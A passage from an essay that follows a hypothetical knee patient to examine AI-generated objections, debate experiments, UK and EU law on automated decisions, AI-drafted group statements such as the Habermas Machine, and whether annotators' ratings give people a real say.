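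She would have been better off with no objection at all. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the operation is right for her. She expects an honest critic to find a serious objection in 80% of the cases where it is wrong and in 20% of the cases where it is right. If the critic finds nothing worse than the scar, the chance that the operation is right rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

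But if the system mentions the scar to everyone, its failure to find anything worse is no evidence that the operation is suitable for Ruth. The chance that it is suitable is still 50%, but the weak objection has led her to think it is 80%.

Weak objections may also protect a belief from stronger ones. In experiments that William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published in 1961, people read arguments against beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, along with replies to those arguments. This made them harder to persuade when they later encountered an attack on the same belief. McGuire compared the effect to a vaccine. Ruth may similarly pay less attention when her neighbour describes a bad recovery, because the tablet has already "covered the downsides".

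John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people learn little from opposing arguments if they hear them only from their own teachers, along with the refutations. They need to hear these arguments "from persons who actually believe them". A language model may not believe anything, but we can still ask whether its developers trained or instructed it to find the best objection.

A system's criticism of itself may still be useful. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders, Catherine Yeh and colleagues trained language models to critique summaries, including model-written ones. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. However, the measurements also suggested that a model may have relevant knowledge that it can't or doesn't put into a critique. For example, a model that could recognise the missing recovery period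 as a flaw might still write about the scar instead.

### Does a second AI help people judge?

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 39.1% of the 115 respondents said they used another tool or agent to review an agent's work. But looking for mistakes isn't quite the same as arguing for a different answer, as an opponent would.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman, Sheriff Issaka and colleagues tested whether hearing an opposing argument helps people judge factual claims about Covid-19. People either heard from one AI adviser or watched two advisers argue opposite sides. They were 10% more accurate overall with the debate. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream views on the subject but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had the most to correct.

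An earlier experiment found a larger effect. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read. The participants were right 88% of the time after a debate between two models that could read the stories, and 60% of the time without help. The 60% baseline is rather easy to beat, since people without the story or any arguments about it are mostly guessing.

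How well debate performs depends heavily on what it is compared with. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges in place of people. Debate beat a single adviser who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. When the judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed.

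Some experiments with human judges have also found no benefit from opposing arguments. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people hard reading questions with a short argument for the correct answer and another for a wrong one. The arguments didn't improve people's performance, and neither did a second round in which each side answered the other. Humans wrote the arguments, so ones written by current models might help more. But the results are a reason not to assume that seeing both sides always helps.

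An opponent seems most likely to help Ruth where it can show her facts she couldn't find herself, such as how many patients her age still have pain after a year. She would rely heavily on it for those facts, so it needs access to the hospital's results and she needs some way to check what it quotes. The experiments also used questions with right answers, and a debate can't settle how much she should mind three months of recovery.

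The choice of critic matters as well. A second system trained on the same patients' ticks may well make similar omissions. One that sees only the two plans on the tablet can argue for injections, but can't point out that exercise is missing. A patients' organisation could choose the critic, give it all twelve plans, and judge it by whether patients learned of drawbacks they later thought important. It shouldn't reward the critic when patients refuse treatment, since a persuasive critic could talk Ruth out of an operation she needs.

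### What the law counts as human involvement

On this subject, legislators and courts have mostly asked whether a person was really involved in a decision that a machine prepared. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee just press a button. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

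The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a decision split between two organisations in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely someone was to repay, and a lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might get an explanation from neither organisation, because the agency would owe none and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

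Ruth's list of two plans looks rather like SCHUFA's score, because a system produced the list earlier in the process and Dr Lund relied on it. The comparison isn't exact, since the case was about scores and contracts, and the judgment doesn't bind British courts. Still, the comparison suggests looking for the decision at the point where the options narrowed, even if somebody signed later.

The UK now has its own rules, in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator interprets this phrase in a draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). Involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". For each decision, the reviewer should:

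- assess it at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough either, because the unchecked decisions still involve no human.

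This guidance was not yet final in November 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed in May and the ICO had expected to publish the final version that summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still called its guidance on the subject "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice should follow, probably not before 2027.

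Dr Lund would fail several of the draft criteria if he saw only the two plans on Ruth's tablet. He couldn't consider why the system had dropped the others, and he became involved after it had dropped them. But the hospital could deny that the system made a decision. The ICO excludes a machine that only applies a simple rule that a person set, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts. If the managers had ruled that nobody would be offered exercise before spring, the decision was theirs, and they should answer for it. If the system assessed Ruth's file and ranked exercise fifth, it looks more like the hospital software in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), which sorts incoming patients by urgency. The ICO treats that as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved.

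If Ruth's case falls under these rules, Article 22C requires the hospital to give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The *Data Protection Act 2018* requires the same safeguards for decisions by the police and other law enforcement bodies. These rights cover much of the test for a real objection, particularly knowledge and effect.

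The hospital would also need a special justification, because the system uses information about Ruth's health. Her explicit consent is one possibility, but it would again raise all the difficulties about consenting to the process in advance.

The safeguards apply only if there was no meaningful human involvement, so Ruth loses these particular rights if Dr Lund's review was good enough. That may be fair if he has checked everything, but the hospital will usually be the first to judge whether he did, and organisations tend to judge themselves generously. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and only 2% reported no oversight. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the regulator looked at recruitment and found that many employers described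 their tools as "decision-support" although there was often no meaningful human involvement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on them, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". EU legislators have postponed these requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, which can include medical devices.

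### When the person decides for herself

All these rules fit best when an organisation does something to a person. In August 2026, for example, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for how it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software automatically blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and they lost the income they would have earned through Uber. The company has appealed. Nobody had asked the drivers to approve anything, so the case depended on whether anyone at Uber had really reviewed the decisions.

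If a hospital's software cancelled Ruth's operation, she could demand that a human look at the decision. When software persuades her to have the operation, a human has already made the final decision, because Ruth ticked the box herself. She had the authority to say no, and her refusal would have decided the matter, so she was amply involved by the standards written for reviewers. But those standards weren't written to establish whether a decision-maker's own reasons came from the system she was supposed to control.

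Ruth has some legal protection. The GDPR's introductory text says that consent to the use of personal data isn't free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it "without detriment", which is close to Simmons's condition about consequences. The duty in *McCulloch* to describe reasonable alternatives covers the operation itself, and Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some forms of harmful manipulation. But none of these gives her a general right to have someone else argue the other side, or to learn why the system picked the reasons it showed her.

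Perhaps the law should not let officials inspect every patient's reasons, since that would threaten the freedom that consent protects. Regulating what the hospital does would be less intrusive. For example, the law could require the hospital to disclose what the AI system left out and forbid it from asking again after a refusal. Patients could then decide as thoughtfully or as carelessly as they liked.

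### The cost of being asked

Each of these protections takes somebody's time. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that permission requests defeat the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". More screens can also make approval more reflexive, because people's attention falls quickly over a long series of prompts. If a hospital asked Ruth to confirm her choice five times, she might tick all five boxes with less care than she would have given to one.

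Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recognised in a call for evidence about AI agents that extra notifications and approval steps may add "friction" but suggested that they may be necessary. The ICO also mentioned human approval for high-risk actions, which implies that other actions could go ahead without it.

It seems right for a reviewer to spend more time on the plans that could cause permanent harm. Suppose Dr Lund has two hours to review 40 plans. If he treats them all alike, each gets three minutes. If only eight involve surgery and he spends one minute on each of the others, he has 11 minutes for each surgical plan. The review still takes two hours, but the patients who could suffer permanent harm get nearly four times as much of his attention.

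*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends something similar for software. A prompt could tell the user whether an action can be undone and how, and ask for an additional confirmation if it can't. The type of action is a poor guide by itself, because deleting a file with a good backup may matter less than changing a setting that nobody can restore. The article cites an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming everything at the end, by which point an early mistake may already have spoiled the rest.

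The hospital should be equally careful about timing. It could treat Ruth's first appointment, her blood tests and her place on the surgical list as three small, reversible steps. But by the morning of the operation, her daughter has taken a month off work and Ruth has found someone else to look after her grandson. She can still cancel, but doing so would be much harder than at the start. The hospital should ask the extra questions before she makes those arrangements, without imposing a long compulsory delay, because waiting can do lasting harm to a patient in severe pain.

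Someone also has to decide which choices are serious. A method that sorts decisions by their immediate effects would probably miss the removal of exercise from Ruth's list, because nothing happened to her when the system dropped it. Yet that removal may have done more to bring about a permanent operation than anything she read afterwards. For omissions like this, the hospital could add one line above the two plans rather than another confirmation screen. The line could say "We considered ten others. See which, and why we left them out", with a button to ask for any of them back. Most patients would scroll past it in a second or two, but a patient who wanted to wait for a physiotherapist could say so before anyone booked the surgeon.

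## What does a group's approval of AI-drafted proposals show?

Ruth Adler can decide about her own knee, but the other members of the hospital's panel can outvote her when it soon decides whether to keep the screening system. Suppose the system drafts the proposal to keep it, and seven of the nine members approve while Ruth votes no. The system will continue to choose treatment options for her and for thousands of patients who had no vote.

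Ruth's own consent can't justify this result, because she didn't give it. The hospital needs what political scientists call losers' consent, where people on the losing side accept a decision as fair while still thinking it is wrong. Ruth would have some reason to accept the result if her vote counted as much as anyone's, the other members thought about her objection, and she could raise it again next year. A record of seven approvals shows how many people voted yes, but not whether those conditions held.

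### Power, listening and deference

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) measures participation by how much power people have over the outcome. She was writing about American urban programmes, in which officials often invited poor residents to meetings and then did what they had already planned. She doesn't count the bottom two of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people may hear and be heard but can't make anyone act on what they say. Real power begins with partnership, where officials have to negotiate, and increases with delegated power and then citizen control.

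If the managers can ignore the panel's vote, Ruth is on the placation rung at best, however well the system drafts. But the ladder doesn't measure how the panel's members treat each other. They could have complete control of the decision and still vote without listening to her.

Mary Scudder argues in *Beyond Empathy and Inclusion* (2020) that democratic deliberation depends on uptake, or fair consideration of what others say. Listeners needn't agree with a speaker or share her feelings. It was up to Ruth to give uptake when she weighed the paragraph on her tablet, but on the panel the other members owe it to her.

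Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) focuses more on people who don't take part in the deliberation. Some reformers want small, randomly chosen assemblies to decide for everybody, because their members have time to study the issue. Lafont objects that all other citizens would have to defer blindly to the assembly's conclusions. Members may change their minds as they deliberate, so an outsider can't assume she would agree with them just because they resembled her at the start. Citizens also defer to elected politicians, but they can vote them out.

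### How a machine drafts a group's statement

The best-known system for writing group statements dates from 2024. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A group of about five people used it as follows:

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
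2. A language model used the opinions to write a set of candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings, and the system showed the group the candidates that did best.
5. The members rated and ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
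6. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winner. The system used the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members ranked in turn.
7. The members chose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

The process took about 15 minutes per question. Step 4 simulates an election before anyone has voted, so the accuracy of the predictions matters a good deal. Suppose a panel of five is discussing the screening system, and the language model writes three candidates. "Keep" would leave the system as it is, "List" would keep it but tell patients which plans it discards, and "Suspend" would stop it until outsiders have checked it.

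| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two surgeons | Keep | List | Suspend |
| Two patients | Suspend | List | Keep |
| Ruth | List | Keep | Suspend |

List beats both Keep and Suspend by three votes to two. The Schulze method, the voting rule in the Habermas Machine, selects a candidate that beats each of the others head to head. List therefore wins, although only Ruth ranks it first.

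Suppose the second model wrongly predicts that Ruth prefers Keep to List. Keep then has three first places and wins. It also wins if the language model never writes List, because Ruth prefers Keep to Suspend. Either mistake could result in the group seeing a statement that most members like less than one they haven't seen. As in the setter model, both the members' preferences and the choice of what to show them limit the result.

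Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept both problems in a later article, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). The original system avoided exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse. They also doubt that any model will ever predict people's preferences perfectly, and suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

Members can use the critiques in step 6 to recover a missing option. Ruth could write, "We should tell patients what the system leaves out." But she can't put that sentence into the statement herself, because members write only an opinion and a critique, and otherwise rate, rank and choose. Whether her request appears in the final text depends on how the model rewrites it and whether that version is selected in another round of predictions and votes.

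Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them, though the members still wouldn't be changing the text themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) focuses more on the effort such systems require from people, who must still read, write and return as the discussion evolves. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. That could save Ruth time, but if she left everything to a representative, she might contribute less than she would by spending five minutes on a paragraph.

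### What the endorsements show

The experiments with the Habermas Machine involved 5,734 people in the UK. Most came from an online recruitment platform, and only 200 formed a demographically representative sample. Those 200 took part in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions in 2023. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) wrongly describes all 5,734 as a representative sample.

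Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by putting 439 people into 75 groups and randomly choosing one member of each to write statements for the rest. The other members preferred the machine's statements to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Raters from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no clear difference in how fairly the statements summarised the members' opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

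Members preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. To check that they weren't simply favouring the latest version, the researchers ran another experiment in which everybody wrote critiques but the machine received them for only some of the revised statements. People ranked the statements for which the machine had received critiques higher. This is better evidence of participation than the comparison with human mediators, because it shows that members' critiques affected the text.

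Groups also became less divided. People moved towards a common position, which widened the gap between the percentages on the two sides of an issue by about eight points on average. The gap didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. In two thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. They may have learned something from the other members, but they had also written their paragraphs in five minutes and may have preferred a longer, more polished text.

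The results for minorities are mixed. Minority members made up 29% of divided groups on average, and a computer analysis of the text gave their opinions 29% of the weight in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. But after deliberation, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The analysis measured how far a statement leaned for or against a proposal, so a statement could give Ruth's side more than its share of the weight and still leave out her reason.

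Uptake in Scudder's sense is harder to find, because the members never read each other's opinions. If Ruth writes about a friend who would have chosen exercise, the model processes her story, and the other members see at most a clause about "patients who want more options". They can't give fair consideration to something they haven't read. Tessler and colleagues reasonably defend this privacy on the grounds that people may speak more freely when nobody will judge them for their views. They also concede that the group may lose some of the trust and empathy that people build by talking to each other.

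*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) collects other criticisms. Volpe (2025) argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the most agreeable statement may work against the kind of discussion he had in mind. Palomo Hernández (2025) points out that choosing what to optimise, what to train on and how to combine opinions already assumes a view about what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

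In response to the worry about consensus, Tessler and colleagues argue that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of their positions. That seems right, but it means the hospital has to check what the members endorsed. If seven members approve the statement "The panel is split over whether to keep the system", they haven't agreed to keep it.

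Tessler and colleagues warn that a system that seeks endorsement from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements. Nearly everyone would approve "The hospital should treat patients fairly", but it would settle nothing. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. Residents could inspect the text at every level. But if one person at each table shares Ruth's objection, and every table's statement leaves out objections that only one person raised, the first round would remove an objection held by 100 people.

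Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join deliberation that an AI would facilitate. The study didn't test their reactions to AI-written statements, so they might change their minds after trying the process. If they stayed away, even a unanimous panel would not include the people most likely to object.

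### A guarantee of representation

A system could write several conflicting statements instead of looking for one that everyone can accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines language models with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Its method turns people's free-text opinions into a short list of statements and matches each person to one of them.

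Suppose the method gives 100 patients five statements, so that each statement stands for 20 people. If any 20 or more patients would all rate some possible statement at least 8 out of 10, the method guarantees that at least one of them will be matched to a statement they rate 8 or higher. This covers any statement the model could have written, including ones nobody has thought of, so it is a stronger guarantee than choosing fairly from a fixed list.

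The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't cover a group of 19 patients who share a view. If exactly 20 share it, the method only has to give one of them a statement they rate 8 or higher. If 40 share it, at least 21 must get such a statement, since otherwise 20 of those left out would form a group that the guarantee protects.

The proof also assumes that the language model can predict exactly how much any person would like any statement, and that it can find the best statement for any set of people out of all the statements that someone could write. No real model can do this. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the method the only one so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation, but people can verify only the proof, which assumes that the model is accurate.

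Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, confirm that the original guarantee fails when the model's answers aren't optimal. They prove a weaker guarantee that fades gradually as the model's errors grow. The larger the errors, the larger a group must be, and the worse its statements must suit its members, before the guarantee rules out the result. Their method doesn't require knowing the size of these errors, so a hospital could use it without knowing how much protection its patients were getting. To find out, the hospital would have to ask some patients to rate new statements and compare their ratings with the model's predictions.

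Fish and colleagues tried their method on opinions about abortion policy from 100 people in the United States. They matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the five resulting statements. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

This is an impressive result on such a deeply divisive subject. But the people who gave these ratings were well represented without having taken part, since they hadn't written any of the opinions behind the statements. Even if Ruth read a statement that expressed her view perfectly, she wouldn't know whether anyone had asked her, or whether her answer could have changed it. The hospital would also still have to decide whether to keep the system, because five good statements of what patients think don't determine that.

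### When the decision goes the other way

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent directly. They recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage. About half had earlier spoken with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display of other participants, placed by a model's prediction of how strongly each person supported the proposal. They could click on a person to hear interview extracts in that person's own voice.

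Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. Those who had seen the display trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. The display had a smaller and less certain effect on their willingness to abide by the result (0.34). People who had given an interview felt more heard, but the display did much less for them, raising their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the interviewees felt more invested in the process and so took the loss harder. If so, asking people to contribute more may make it harder to win their acceptance afterwards.

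In 22 follow-up interviews, participants said that in a fair process they wanted to see who had voted and how, and to read why a proposal had passed or failed. Several asked for a chance to revise a proposal or vote again. One complained that "the majority supported it" isn't a reason. Hearing real voices helped some of them see opponents as people with understandable lives, though it didn't measurably change which policies they supported.

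Participants were willing to let AI collect and organise opinions but not make the final decision. One person feared that the AI might "change my words". Another worried that summaries would distort what people meant, and a third wanted to check them against the transcripts. The display partly addressed this concern by linking its summaries to recordings. It also let users dispute the system's prediction of their view.

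The study can't show whether such a process deserves trust, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance. They chose which profiles to show so that the average support matched the result they were about to announce. Participants who favoured the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly favoured it. This was a sensible way to make sure that every participant was on the losing side, but it meant that the display raised people's trust in decisions their votes couldn't have affected. Ruth's hospital could likewise make its panel more accepting with moving recordings and a clear chart, even if the managers never intended to follow the vote.

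### Minutes of a meeting that hardly happened

Organisations usually show that people participated by counting workshops and submissions and publishing a report on the themes. The facilitator Will Allen argues in *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* (Learning for Sustainability, 2026) that AI can now produce much of this evidence in minutes, so an organisation can meet every reporting requirement in good faith without anyone having worked through a disagreement. Allen cites Arnstein's complaint about empty rituals and accepts that such records were never reliable. But before AI, somebody had to read the submissions to write a convincing summary.

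Allen doesn't want to preserve the effort for its own sake. Reading a hundred-page document and attending three evening meetings is unpaid work that is hardest for people with little time or money. AI can help a patient who writes poor English make her case to the panel. Her submission may then be good evidence of her considered view, but weaker evidence of how she would have described the problem herself.

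He suggests letting participants discuss the material before they see any summary, or asking the AI for three interpretations and showing the group all three. People should also be able to revise the categories, not just comment on the result. Suppose the system files Ruth's objection under "communication preferences". She might accept every word of the summary and still want to move her point to "treatments patients never hear about", which would help her more than commenting on the report because the managers would then have to answer her objection.

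### Does rating an AI's answers give anyone a say?

Many more people help to shape AI systems as paid annotators, whose ratings developers use to train the models. Companies can then say that human judgement guided the result. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three things that an annotator's judgement could be:

- An extension of the designers' judgement. The annotator answers as the designers would if they had time, and they may overrule her whenever they disagree.
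- Evidence. She helps the designers to find out something, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive.
- An exercise of authority. Her judgement gives the designers a reason to act because of whom she represents, even if they think she is wrong.

Only authority would give annotators the kind of say that Ruth has on a panel with binding votes. Coyne thinks a lone annotator can't have authority just by holding the job. Annotators would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developers would have to agree to be bound by their judgments. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", and dismissing its members for disagreeing with the developers or with each other would make no sense.

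Practice has often been different. In 2022, the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They generally turned away prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This is a coherent way to extend the designers' judgement, and the researchers described it candidly, but it would be misleading to present the same ratings as the public's view. Coyne warns that a company could disguise its responsibility for a decision in this way, by appearing to hand the decision to annotators while keeping control of it.

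He would give annotators authority mainly over questions such as how a model should handle political controversies, where reasonable people disagree and the answer affects everyone. A company may reasonably decide whether its model sounds cheerful or formal, and experts should answer questions about the right dose of a drug.

Even then, a rating is a narrow way to take part. Annotators usually choose between answers written by a model. If both answers assume that surgery is the normal treatment for a worn knee, annotators can't reject that assumption by choosing between them. They may not know what their choices will be used to teach, and the record may not even match what they chose, since participants in Wu's experiment rarely objected when he secretly swapped their answers. Each rating has a tiny effect, but this isn't a decisive objection, because the same is true of a vote in a national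 election. However, a voter knows what the election will decide and can campaign for a candidate who isn't yet on the ballot.

Lafont's objection also applies to Coyne's mini-legislature. Even if a company chose its annotators at random and followed their ratings faithfully, everyone else would have to live with values that a few hundred strangers had settled by clicking on one of two answers. An assembly can at least publish its arguments for outsiders to examine, but a click doesn't record the annotator's reasons.

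Coyne discusses a variation that partly avoids this, in which a representative group chooses written principles and an AI system applies them when it judges a model's answers. Outsiders can read a principle and argue against it, though they still need to check how the system applies it. If Ruth's hospital trains its system on patients' ticks, it learns which paragraphs get approval, but no patient has decided how the system should address other patients. The hospital could instead ask a randomly chosen panel whether every recommendation must begin with its main drawback, commit beforehand to following the answer, and publish the arguments on both sides so that a patient who disliked the rule would know what to challenge.
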